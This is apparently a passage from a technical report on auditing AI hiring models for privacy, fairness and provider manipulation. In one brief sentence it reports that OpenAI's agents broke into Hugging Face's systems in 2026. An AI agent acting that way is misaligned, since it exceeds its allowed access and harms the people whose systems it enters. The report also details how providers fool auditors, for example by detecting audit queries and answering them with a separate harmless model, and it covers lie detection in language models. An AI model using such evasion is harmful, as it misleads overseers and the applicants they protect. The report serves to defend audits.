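Tests of language models are especially likely to compare members and non-members that differ in more than whether they were in the training data. Developers rarely release a random part of the data held back from training, so researchers often use text published after the training date as the non-members. An auditor can check for this flaw by training a classifier on the records alone, without access to the audited model. If the classifier separates members from non-members better than chance, the test needs a new sample. The best remedy is for the provider to pick the non-members at random before training starts.

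### Text that language models reproduce

In a basic extraction test, the auditor gives a language model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model reproduces the rest word for word. The extraction rate is the share of tested passages that the model reproduces this way.

This rate depends on how the system picks each word. Greedy generation always takes the most likely one. If the true next word has a probability of 40% at some point and a different word has 60%, greedy generation never reproduces the passage. A system that picks words at random according to their probabilities could still produce it in up to 40% of attempts. A probabilistic test finds such passages by multiplying the probabilities of all the words in the true text.

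*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares the two tests on *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The extraction rate was 7.24% with greedy generation and 20.91% with the probabilistic test, so greedy generation missed about two-thirds of the extractable passages.

Commercial models can reproduce very long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* researchers could recover almost word for word from four models released in 2025. They recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. An auditor can't assume similar rates for job applications, because a famous novel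 probably appears many times in the training data, whereas a CV may appear only once.

For a language model adapted to hiring, the auditor should test applications from the adaptation data alongside others that the model was not trained on. Phone numbers, dates of birth and other details that nobody could guess make a better test than stock phrases such as "references available on", which any model can complete without having memorised a CV.

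### What differential privacy guarantees

An attack can only find leaks. Differential privacy limits them for every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It is a property of a training procedure, which involves random choices, and not of one finished model. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results:

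P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The probability of any result an attacker might look for is therefore at most e^ε times what it would be without Maria's record, plus δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Delta allows for failures of the epsilon guarantee. A procedure that published each record with probability delta would satisfy the definition of differential privacy even with an epsilon of zero. With 100,000 records and a delta of 0.00001, it would publish one record on average, so delta should be well below 1 divided by the number of records.

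The table gives the best results that a membership attack could achieve under each guarantee when delta is zero.

| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest accuracy with equal numbers of members and non-members | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An epsilon of 8 does not by itself rule out an attack that identifies nearly everyone in the training data. In tests, known attacks on such models identify far fewer people, but a better attack could identify more. A proof that epsilon is at most 0.69, with a negligible delta, would settle the privacy claim for the hiring model. Since e^0.69 is about 2, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of people outside the training data could then correctly flag at most about 2% of the people in it.

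### Training with clipped gradients and added noise

Providers usually train private models with differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights using gradients, which here show how each weight should change to reduce the error on a record. DP-SGD limits the influence of each record and then hides it in noise. Each step has five parts:

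1. Select each record for the current batch independently, with probability q.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each selected record.
3. Clip the gradients: if one is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ × C to every number in the sum.
5. Adjust the weights using the noisy sum.

If the limit C is 1 and Maria's application produces a gradient of length 5, the program divides that gradient by 5. After clipping, adding or removing one record can change the sum by at most C. This maximum change, called the sensitivity, determines how much noise the guarantee requires. Calculations that use only the noisy results can't weaken the guarantee, so it holds however people query the model.

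Clipping and noise reduce accuracy, and the loss is often largest for small groups. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reports 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8. The network that Carlini and colleagues attacked, which was trained without differential privacy, reached 92%, though the two networks also differed in other ways.

Each step uses up some privacy, and the calculation that adds up the loss is called accounting. Steinke and colleagues give a simple version:

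total = number of steps × ln[1 + q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)]

The total is in units of Rényi differential privacy, a related measure that adds up from step to step. Accounting programs convert such totals into an epsilon for a chosen delta. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, used 2,500 steps, a q of 8.19% and a σ of 2.62 for an epsilon of 8 with a delta of 0.00001. The formula gives a total of 2.6 for these settings. Doubling the steps would raise it to 5.2, and doubling q instead would raise it to 10.5, because the formula squares q.

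### What to check behind a stated epsilon

NIST's 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees (SP 800-226) present a guarantee as a pyramid, with epsilon and the unit of privacy at the top. These depend on the algorithm and the software, which in turn depend on the security of the raw data. A provider that states only "epsilon is 2" therefore omits most of what an auditor needs to check.

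The unit of privacy is whatever the guarantee counts as one record. If the guarantee protects single applications and Maria applied five times, an epsilon of 2 per application becomes 10 for Maria. The provider should specify whether the two datasets in the definition differ by adding or removing a record or by replacing one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so it can double epsilon. The guarantee covers only the data used in private training. If the provider adapted a general language model with DP-SGD, the guarantee covers the applications but not the web pages from earlier training.

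To check the accounting, the auditor recalculates epsilon from the number of steps, the sampling rate, the noise and delta. These figures should come from the training logs, since the provider may have trained for longer than planned.

The usual privacy accounting assumes that the training program selects each record independently at every step. Many programs instead shuffle the data once per pass and take batches of fixed size in order. The true epsilon can then be higher than the calculated one. The auditor has to read the code that forms the batches, because the accounting program can't detect the difference.

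Errors in differential privacy code are common. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, which is widely used for private training, and found 13 violations that affected the guarantees. The paper's tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every component that adds noise. It then replays the program on a dataset that differs by one record, with the same random numbers and the recorded outputs. If anything else in the program changes, private data have leaked into a part that shouldn't depend on them.

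The tool also measures how far one record shifts the input to each noise component. If the program declares a sensitivity of 1 but the measured shift is 3, the program adds too little noise. This check takes much less computation than attacking the finished model, and it locates the error. But it covers only the pairs of datasets that the auditor tries, so passing it does not prove that the program is differentially private.

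Tuning runs are easy to leave out of the privacy budget. Suppose the provider trained 20 versions on the same applications, each with an epsilon of 1, and released the most accurate. The provider can't report an epsilon of 1, because the choice of version also depends on the private data. Adding up the runs gives an epsilon of 20, though more careful accounting may justify a lower total. The auditor should ask for the log of every run on the private data, including abandoned ones.

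Differential privacy does not secure applications stored in an unprotected folder, a problem NIST places at the base of its pyramid. The auditor needs to check who can open the raw data, the separate gradients and any models saved without noise.

### From an attack to a lower bound on epsilon

The definition of differential privacy also provides a test. Let S be the set of results for which an attack flags Maria as a member. The probability of a result in S is the attack's TPR if her record was in the data and its FPR if it was not. The definition then becomes:

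TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and therefore:

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) ÷ FPR]

With a TPR of 5%, an FPR of 0.1% and a negligible delta, epsilon is at least ln(50), or about 3.9.

Both rates are estimates, so the auditor has to allow for sampling error. Suppose the provider's procedure ran 10,000 times with Maria's record and 10,000 times without it, and the attack flagged her in 500 of the runs with her record and 10 of the runs without it. With 95% confidence, the TPR is at least 4.58% and the FPR is at most 0.184%, so epsilon is at least ln(4.58 ÷ 0.184), or 3.2. This refutes a claim that epsilon is 2. With only 1,000 runs of each kind, 50 flags and 1 flag would give the same rates, but the lower bound on epsilon would fall to 1.9, too low to refute the claim.

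A lower bound on epsilon cannot prove a claim that epsilon is at most 8. A lower bound of 3.2 is consistent with a true epsilon of 8 or of 20, because a stronger attack or a more vulnerable record might reveal more. Proving an upper limit requires the mathematical analysis, correct code and correct privacy accounting.

### Auditing in one training run

Nobody will train a large model 20,000 times for an audit. Steinke and colleagues showed how to get a valid lower bound from one run, using canaries, which are records inserted into the training data so that their later detectability measures leakage. For the hiring model, the auditor would:

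1. Write 1,000 fictitious applications to serve as canaries.
2. Toss a fair coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data.
3. Have the provider train the model once.
4. Score each canary, for example by how much the model's loss on it fell during training.
5. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were left out, abstaining on the others if the scores are unclear.
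6. Compare the guesses with the coin tosses.

Because coin tosses decide membership, the members and non-members can't differ systematically in date or source. Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. If delta is zero, seeing the model can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so a guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Steinke and colleagues proved that, even though all the canaries share one training run, the total number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given number than if each guess were independently right with that probability.

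Suppose the auditor guesses on all 1,000 canaries and gets 800 right. With 95% confidence, the probability of a correct guess is at least 0.778:

ε ≥ ln(0.778 ÷ 0.222) ≈ 1.25

The bell-curve approximation gives a lower bound of 1.26 on epsilon. Abstaining when unsure can raise this bound. If the auditor made only the 100 most confident guesses and got 95 right, epsilon would be at least about 2.2.

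The auditor has to fix the number of guesses in advance or choose it using separate canaries. Steinke and colleagues instead tried several numbers and reported the highest bound, which they acknowledge reduces the real confidence below the stated 95%. The auditor also has to be involved before training begins. Canaries can slightly harm the model as well. In one experiment, 5,000 of them lowered its accuracy from 78% to 76%.

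Even with a perfect attack, the method's lower bound on epsilon falls short of the true value. In an idealised example with Gaussian noise, the exact guarantee was an epsilon of 4.38 with a delta of 0.00001. The best lower bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. The proof has to allow for procedures whose rare failures expose many canaries at once. Real training probably doesn't fail this way, but the method can't rule it out.

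### How close lower bounds come to the claimed value

The gap between the lower bound and the claimed epsilon depends mainly on how much access the auditor has. In the white-box tests of Steinke and colleagues, the auditor saw every step of training and inserted canaries with gradients designed to be easy to detect. The lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for claimed epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

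Agrawal and colleagues narrowed the gap considerably. Earlier methods reduce each canary's score to a guess of "in" or "out", which discards how clear each decision was. Over thousands of steps, the scores of included and excluded canaries each approximately follow a bell curve. Agrawal and colleagues estimate both curves, with a margin for sampling error, and calculate the epsilon that corresponds to the curves' overlap. For a claimed epsilon of 8, their lower bound was about 6.7. Their guarantee depends on the bell-curve assumption, which their experiments supported for DP-SGD.

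They also planted three errors in a training program with a claimed epsilon of 8, and compared their method with one by Steinke and colleagues and a later one by Mahloujifar and colleagues. An audit detects an error if its lower bound on epsilon is above 8.

| Training program | True epsilon | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
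| Twice as many steps as the noise allows for | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate in the accounts | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |

The new method detected all three errors, the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues detected two, and the original method detected none. An auditor using the original method on the last program would have reported a lower bound of 5.5 on epsilon, which looks consistent with the claim, although the true epsilon was nearly three times the claimed value.

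Black-box audits are much weaker because the auditor can only add ordinary records to the training data and study the finished model. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) adjusted the pixels of their canaries so that a model would fit them well if trained on them and badly otherwise. For a claimed epsilon of 8, the best lower bounds were about 0.7 for models trained from scratch and between 1.2 and 1.5 for models pretrained on public pictures. With ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures as canaries, the same procedure gave 0.4 and 0.7 respectively.

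Stronger attacks also improve audits. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, trained a second network to predict the normal range of scores for each picture, so that the audit could detect unusually high ones. This raised some lower bounds nearly threefold, but the highest was still about 0.5. Rita and colleagues used neighbours and a saved early model to raise the lower bound on CIFAR-10 from 1.29 to 1.78. Shadow models gave 2.99, so much of the leakage still went undetected.

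Canaries can also interfere with one another. If two fictitious applications are alike, training on one improves the model's score on the other, and the auditor may wrongly guess that both were included. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) choose canaries that are easy to detect but have little effect on each other. Their method found more leakage than earlier ways of designing canaries and needed up to 100 times less computation.

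The remaining black-box gap has two possible explanations. Standard accounting assumes that an attacker sees every training step, so someone who sees only the finished model may learn less. The attacks may also still be too weak. An auditor who finds a lower bound of 1.2 against a claimed epsilon of 8 can't tell which explanation is right, and shouldn't report 1.2 as the model's epsilon. To test whether the provider implemented DP-SGD correctly, the auditor should ask for white-box access during training and a code review.

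### When EU authorities treat a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to anonymous information, so providers have a strong incentive to describe their models as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out its test for anonymity in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board considers that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case.

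A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A hiring model that only one employer's recruiters can query therefore presents a different risk from one whose weights anyone can download. A model whose purpose is to supply information about people in its training data can't be anonymous.

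The opinion sets no maximum epsilon, TPR or extraction rate. It lists differential privacy as one relevant safeguard, and the attacks it lists for testing include membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training data. A low extraction rate would therefore not be enough if a membership attack could confidently identify past applicants. An epsilon of 8 would not be enough either, because a guarantee that weak permits near-perfect membership inference.

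A model that fails the test can still be lawful, but data protection law then applies to the model itself, and the provider needs a legal basis for processing the data in it. The provider also has to document the steps it took to make the model anonymous. If an authority can't confirm from this documentation that the steps were effective, it may find that the provider breached its duty of accountability, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

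## Auditor access and manipulation by the provider

An auditor often depends on the provider for both the data and the model's answers, and a provider that wants to pass the audit can tamper with either. Researchers call it fairwashing when a provider makes a biased model look fair without changing how it treats people.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library. Meta then reportedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found, so the library looked cleaner to the regulators even though Meta was not systematically filtering out scams.

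### Choosing the sample

Suppose the provider of the invented hiring model must give the auditor the records of 200 men and 200 women from its 2,000 applicants. A random sample would include about 90 selected men and 76 selected women. If the provider instead includes 83 selected people of each sex, the 7-point gap in selection rates disappears from the sample, although every record is genuine.

A regulator with all 2,000 records would struggle to prove that the provider had cheated. In random samples of this size, the gap has a standard error of 4.4 points, so about one sample in nine would be off by 7 points or more. With 400 people of each sex, the standard error falls to 2.7 points, and only about one sample in 100 would be off by that much.

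Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, built an algorithm that picks such samples and showed that the fraud is hard to detect. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, measured how much a provider could raise the impact ratio without being detected by a regulator that holds the full data and runs seven statistical tests at the 95% level. They assumed that the provider knows the tests and can keep drawing samples until one passes. Some of their methods also altered records or created new ones. The table gives the highest impact ratio reached without detection by any of the tests.

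| Data | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, 1994 census) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income (newer data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No gain |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On three of the seven datasets, a model that failed the four-fifths rule could pass undetected. Two of these datasets were already fairly close to the threshold. In the fraud data, only about 1% of cases were positive, so changing a few was enough. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to choose the sample themselves, make it large and combine several tests.

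### Altering the answers

If the auditor chooses the applicants, the provider can still change the model's answers. Godinot and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of changes that could bring a gap in selection rates within the tolerance:

changed answers ≥ (gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

For the invented model, the provider can remove the whole gap by reporting 0.07 × 1,000 = 70 rejected women as selected. This raises the women's selection rate from 38% to 45%, the same as the men's, and changes 3.5% of the 2,000 answers in the audit. If a gap of 5 points is allowed, 20 changes are enough. Cheating is easier when the group is small, because fewer answers have to be changed. If the audit set contained only 100 women, 7 changes would remove the same gap.

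The auditor can catch this by including applicants whose real decisions are already known, for example from rejection letters that the applicants have shared. If m of n answers are false and the auditor knows k real decisions, the chance of catching at least one false answer is:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a known case. If 70 of 2,000 answers are false and q is 1, 50 known cases give the auditor an 83% chance of detection, and 85 give a 95% chance. If q is 0.8, the auditor needs 106 known cases for a 95% chance. The formula assumes that the known cases are spread evenly over the audit set. Since the provider has to lie about rejected women, an auditor who used only rejected women as known cases would need about 25.

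The false answers may also show up in the error rates. Because the men and women in the audit set have different base rates, equal selection rates make their error rates differ. If all 70 women were unqualified, the false positive rate for women would rise from 10% to 22%, while the men's stayed at 10%. Truthful answers could produce the same pattern, so it is a reason to investigate but does not prove fraud. An auditor who measures only selection rates would miss the difference in error rates. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) calls demographic parity the easiest measure to manipulate, because it depends only on the model's outputs.

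### Keeping a separate model for the audit

A provider can deceive an auditor by using one model for the audit and another for real decisions, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes an attack of this kind by Slack and colleagues on audits that rely on explanations of a model's decisions. They built a detector that recognised the auditor's queries because they looked unlike the training data. A harmless model answered those queries, and a biased model answered the rest.

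A provider may also offer a simple model as an explanation of a complex one. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed how to build a simple model that imitates the complex one but is fairer. Close agreement between the two does not rule out fairwashing, because *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that the simple model can match the complex one closely, even on new groups of people, while being much less unfair. An auditor can check whether the simple model imitates the complex one equally well for men and women. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that any imperfect imitation will show some difference, and that auditors cannot eliminate fairwashing in general.

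The provider can also replace the model after the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) introduced the goal of a manipulation-proof audit, which limits how unfair the replacement can be. The auditor keeps the audit set and can query the deployed model on it again at any time, so the replacement must give the same answers for people in the audit set, but the provider can change the answers for everyone else.

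How much protection this gives depends on the type of model. If the auditor knows that the provider uses a very simple rule, a few answers may reveal most of the others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied models flexible enough to fit any set of answers. With such a model, the decision on one applicant reveals nothing about the decision on any other. They proved that no way of choosing queries for these models, even one that adapts to earlier answers, can do better than random sampling. In experiments with common models for tabular data, they also found that more flexible models left more room for manipulation.

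### How much bias can return after the audit

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a provider could widen the gap after passing. They assume a fixed set of people, a provider that can deploy any model it likes, and an auditor who can hold it to its answers for B of those people. The provider widens the gap by selecting men whom the audited model rejected and rejecting women whom it selected. If N is the number of people in those two categories:

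increase in gap ≥ (N − B) ÷ size of the larger group

In the invented model, N is 550 + 380 = 930. If the auditor checks 500 people, the gap can grow by at least (930 − 500) ÷ 1,000 = 0.43, or 43 points, from 7 to 50. This assumes that all 500 are among those 930 people. A random sample of 500 would include only about a quarter of the 930, and the gap could then reach about 77 points.

An audit set also has to give a fair picture of the model, which prevents the auditor from concentrating on the vulnerable cases. If it must contain 250 men and 250 women and measure the gap to within 3 points, the smallest possible increase rises from 43 to 65.5 points:

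[930 − 250 × (1 + 0.07 + 0.03)] ÷ 1,000 = 0.655

Both results are exact when the groups are the same size, as they are here, but they describe a provider that doesn't care whether its model works. A hiring model with a gap of 77 points would have to select most men and reject most women regardless of their qualifications, and the employer would soon notice. Changing some of a real model's answers also affects others. In experiments with logistic regression on the COMPAS data, requiring the provider to keep about 50 answers unchanged left it very little room to add bias. A small audit therefore can't provide a guarantee, but a provider that needs an accurate model has much less freedom than in the worst case.

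### Prior knowledge and a second source of data

An auditor who already knows something about the right answers can check the provider's answers for signs of tampering. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) proved that this check fails if the provider has the same knowledge, for example because the auditor uses a public dataset, since the provider can then find answers that are both fair and plausible. Their proof assumes that such answers exist, which must be true if an honest provider could pass the audit.

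A private set of correctly labelled cases works better. The auditor counts how often the answers disagree with the labels and suspects manipulation if the error rate exceeds a set limit. The invented model makes 290 errors in 2,000 decisions, or 14.5%. If the provider picked 70 of the rejected women at random and changed their results to "selected", about 9 changes would correct an error and 61 would create one, raising the error rate to about 17%. The auditor would suspect manipulation if the limit were 15%, but not if it were 20%.

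In experiments on American employment data and photographs of celebrities, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, depending on how many errors the auditor tolerated. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then set the tolerated error rate at that of the best available model and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. The bias that could be hidden fell to zero only for an easy task, recognising whether someone was smiling. On the harder tasks, even unmanipulated models made enough mistakes for a provider to hide false answers among them. Hiring is probably one of the harder tasks, because people disagree about who is qualified.

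An auditor can check for manipulation without correct labels by comparing the audit answers with what ordinary users see. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, proved that an auditor with only the provider's audit interface cannot detect false answers that meet the fairness threshold. For the hiring model, the auditor could also submit applications through the website where people apply and compare the decisions with those from the audit interface.

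The two sources may not match exactly. The audit interface might ask for an applicant's sex, while the website receives only a name. In an experiment on census data, the researchers inferred sex from first names with 94.2% accuracy. The real model had an impact ratio of 0.24, and the simulated provider changed enough answers to raise it to 0.8. The audit used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks and detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

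This method works only if the provider cannot recognise the auditor's applications on the website. The auditor also has to measure the accuracy of the name-based guesses independently, because a provider that supplied this figure could understate it, and the auditor would then mistake false answers for wrong guesses.

An independent source is also less useful if the auditor is not independent. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) shows that when several auditors pool their results, a provider can distort the combined result by colluding with one of them.

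### Edited and cherry-picked models

Some manipulation is still possible when the audited model is the deployed one. Many models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider can exploit this by editing a trained model's parameters to get the answer it wants, or by training many reasonable versions and keeping the most convenient one.

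Editing a model can reverse its decision about one person without changing its predictions for anyone else. On four datasets about credit, income and reoffending, the researchers could do this for every person in the validation data except one. Their measure of prediction error stayed within 1% of the original model's. The method requires roughly as many adjustable parameters as there are people in the data. If a rejected applicant sued, a provider could use the method to produce a model that appeared to justify the rejection.

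Chou and colleagues worked out which kinds of access would expose each practice. They assume that a provider may describe its work vaguely but won't risk the penalties for forging documents.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Cherry-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| The above, plus black-box testing | Passes | Passes |
| The above, plus training data and code | Caught | Passes |
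| The above, plus a plan registered before training | Caught | Caught |

An auditor can detect an edited model by rerunning the training code, because the result won't match. Rerunning the code doesn't reveal that a model was cherry-picked, because it reproduces the chosen model exactly and the code for the rejected versions is missing. Providers can have a good reason to try many versions, since they should look for the least biased of several equally accurate models. But the audit becomes misleading if the provider picks the version that happens to do best on an audit set it has already seen. The auditor can prevent this by using new cases, and can ask the provider to record in advance how it will choose between versions.

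### How access, queries and computing power compare

Goyal and colleagues measured how much each of an auditor's resources contributes to an audit. They simulated auditors with small neural networks, called probes, trained to carry out three audit tasks. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries and the probe's size (a stand-in for computing power), and ran each combination 64 times.

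In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, each on 5,000 artificial records with five features, and used the training penalty described earlier to make this difference vary widely among them. They then trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

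The manipulation task used 1,500 similar classifiers. A dishonest developer returned the model's response to a different input, chosen because it was close to the real input but got the opposite prediction with similar confidence. The probe had to tell honest responses from swapped ones. In the last task, the probe had to recognise lies by four open language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba.

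The fairness results in the table are average errors on a scale where 0.01 is one percentage point. The other results are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped responses | Lies by language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of queries | From 4 up to 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe sizes tested (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
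| Effect of more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | AUC rises by 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, except for the smallest probes | AUC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 queries |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | First internal layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less |

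The number of queries and the computing power mattered most for estimating the fairness gap. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it. With 100 queries and a large probe, an auditor who saw only the outputs was already quite accurate.

An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers detected swapped responses no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08. Adding the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details that later layers discard. Even with all of this access, the average AUC was 0.69, which is too low for an auditor to accuse a provider on the basis of one response.

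In the lie-detection task, access to internal layers could partly replace data. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one internal layer had an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With both, the AUC was 0.98. These results carried over poorly to new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds, and extra data often made it worse.

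The study supports asking for different resources for different audits, but its exact figures are a poor basis for a legal standard. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers and artificial data. The researchers could train the probes because they had over a thousand models with known answers, which a real auditor would not have. The manipulation task tested only one kind of manipulation. A provider that ran a complete second model for the audit would return internal layers that matched each input, so the auditor would find no mismatch.

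### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur treat it as the necessary minimum. Companies resist giving auditors more access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. This concern has some basis, since Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with only query access extracted training data or used a model's answers to train a competing one.

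The company being investigated often sets the limits of the investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

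Protecting trade secrets is a much stronger reason to refuse an auditor a copy of the weights than to refuse most of what the auditor needs. A provider reveals no trade secrets by letting the auditor choose the applicants and keep some known cases hidden. It can also let auditors inspect the weights on its own premises, or run the auditor's program and return the results. These arrangements protect the provider but make the auditor more dependent on it, and few organisations will get them.

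The claim under audit should decide what the auditor asks for. For the four properties, the evidence points to these requirements:

| Property | Needed for a basic test | Needed for a stronger conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Black-box access, many cases chosen by the auditor, and each person's group | Reliable labels of who is qualified; an independent source of real decisions |
| Bias mitigation | The data or model from before and after treatment | The training code and logs, and enough computing power to retrain with and without the mitigation |
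| Robustness | Black-box access for rewording and random changes | The weights, for attacks that use gradients and for proofs about the original network |
| Privacy | Black-box access, plus known members and comparable non-members of the training data | Access during training, the code and the privacy accounts, to check a stated epsilon |

Only the bias row is based on an experiment that directly varied the auditor's access, and that experiment used small models. The mitigation and robustness rows follow from the inputs each test needs. For privacy, white-box audits give much higher lower bounds on epsilon than black-box audits, which is strong evidence that black-box tests miss leaks.

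An auditor can begin a useful test of bias, robustness or privacy with only black-box access, so a provider's refusal to share its weights is not a good reason to skip the audit. Bias mitigation is the exception, because the current model's outputs cannot show what it would have done without the mitigation. Even an auditor who has the weights, data and code needs evidence that the employer is running that model. Zero-knowledge proofs and related cryptographic methods are designed to provide this evidence.

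## Cryptographic and hardware proof that the audited model is the deployed one

If the provider replaces version 3 of the hiring model after the audit, the test results no longer apply. This can also happen by accident, when an engineer loads the wrong file.

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to publish a hash of the audited model in the report. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. Anyone who has the deployed file can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one.

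The hash has to cover everything that affects a decision, including the cut-off and any instructions given to a language model. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) hash a bundle that contains the weights, the compiled program and its lookup tables. Any update changes the hash, so earlier proofs don't apply to the new version.

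Cryptographers often use a commitment, typically a hash of the model combined with a secret random number. The commitment reveals nothing about the model, and the provider cannot later pass off a different model as the committed one.

Neither a hash nor a commitment shows which model is running. A provider could publish the hash of version 3 while using version 4, and applicants and employers couldn't tell, because they see only the decisions and can't recompute the hash. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap". Closing the gap requires evidence about the decisions or the machine that makes them.

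### Proving a fairness figure without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The provider expresses the computation as a series of additions and multiplications, then proves that it carried out every step correctly. The auditor has a negligible chance of accepting a proof of a false statement.

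Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, use such proofs to check the gap in selection rates:

1. The provider commits to the model and to a set of records.
2. For each record, it commits to a decision and proves that the committed model produces that decision.
3. It counts the men, the women and the selected people in each group, and proves that the counts are correct.
4. It proves that the difference between the two selection rates is at most the tolerance.

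The auditor learns that the gap is within the tolerance without learning the weights or the individual decisions. The same approach works for accuracy, by counting correct decisions. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues package results of this kind so that a model's users can check them.

To cover the deployed model, Franzese and colleagues also check real decisions. When someone applies, the provider returns a signed decision, and the applicant's device sends the auditor a hash of the application and the decision. Later, the provider commits to all the recorded decisions and proves that their gap is within the tolerance. The auditor then picks a random sample from each group. For each sampled case, the provider must prove that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the applicant's hash. If cheating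 changed the measured gap by ε and the auditor samples ν people from each group:

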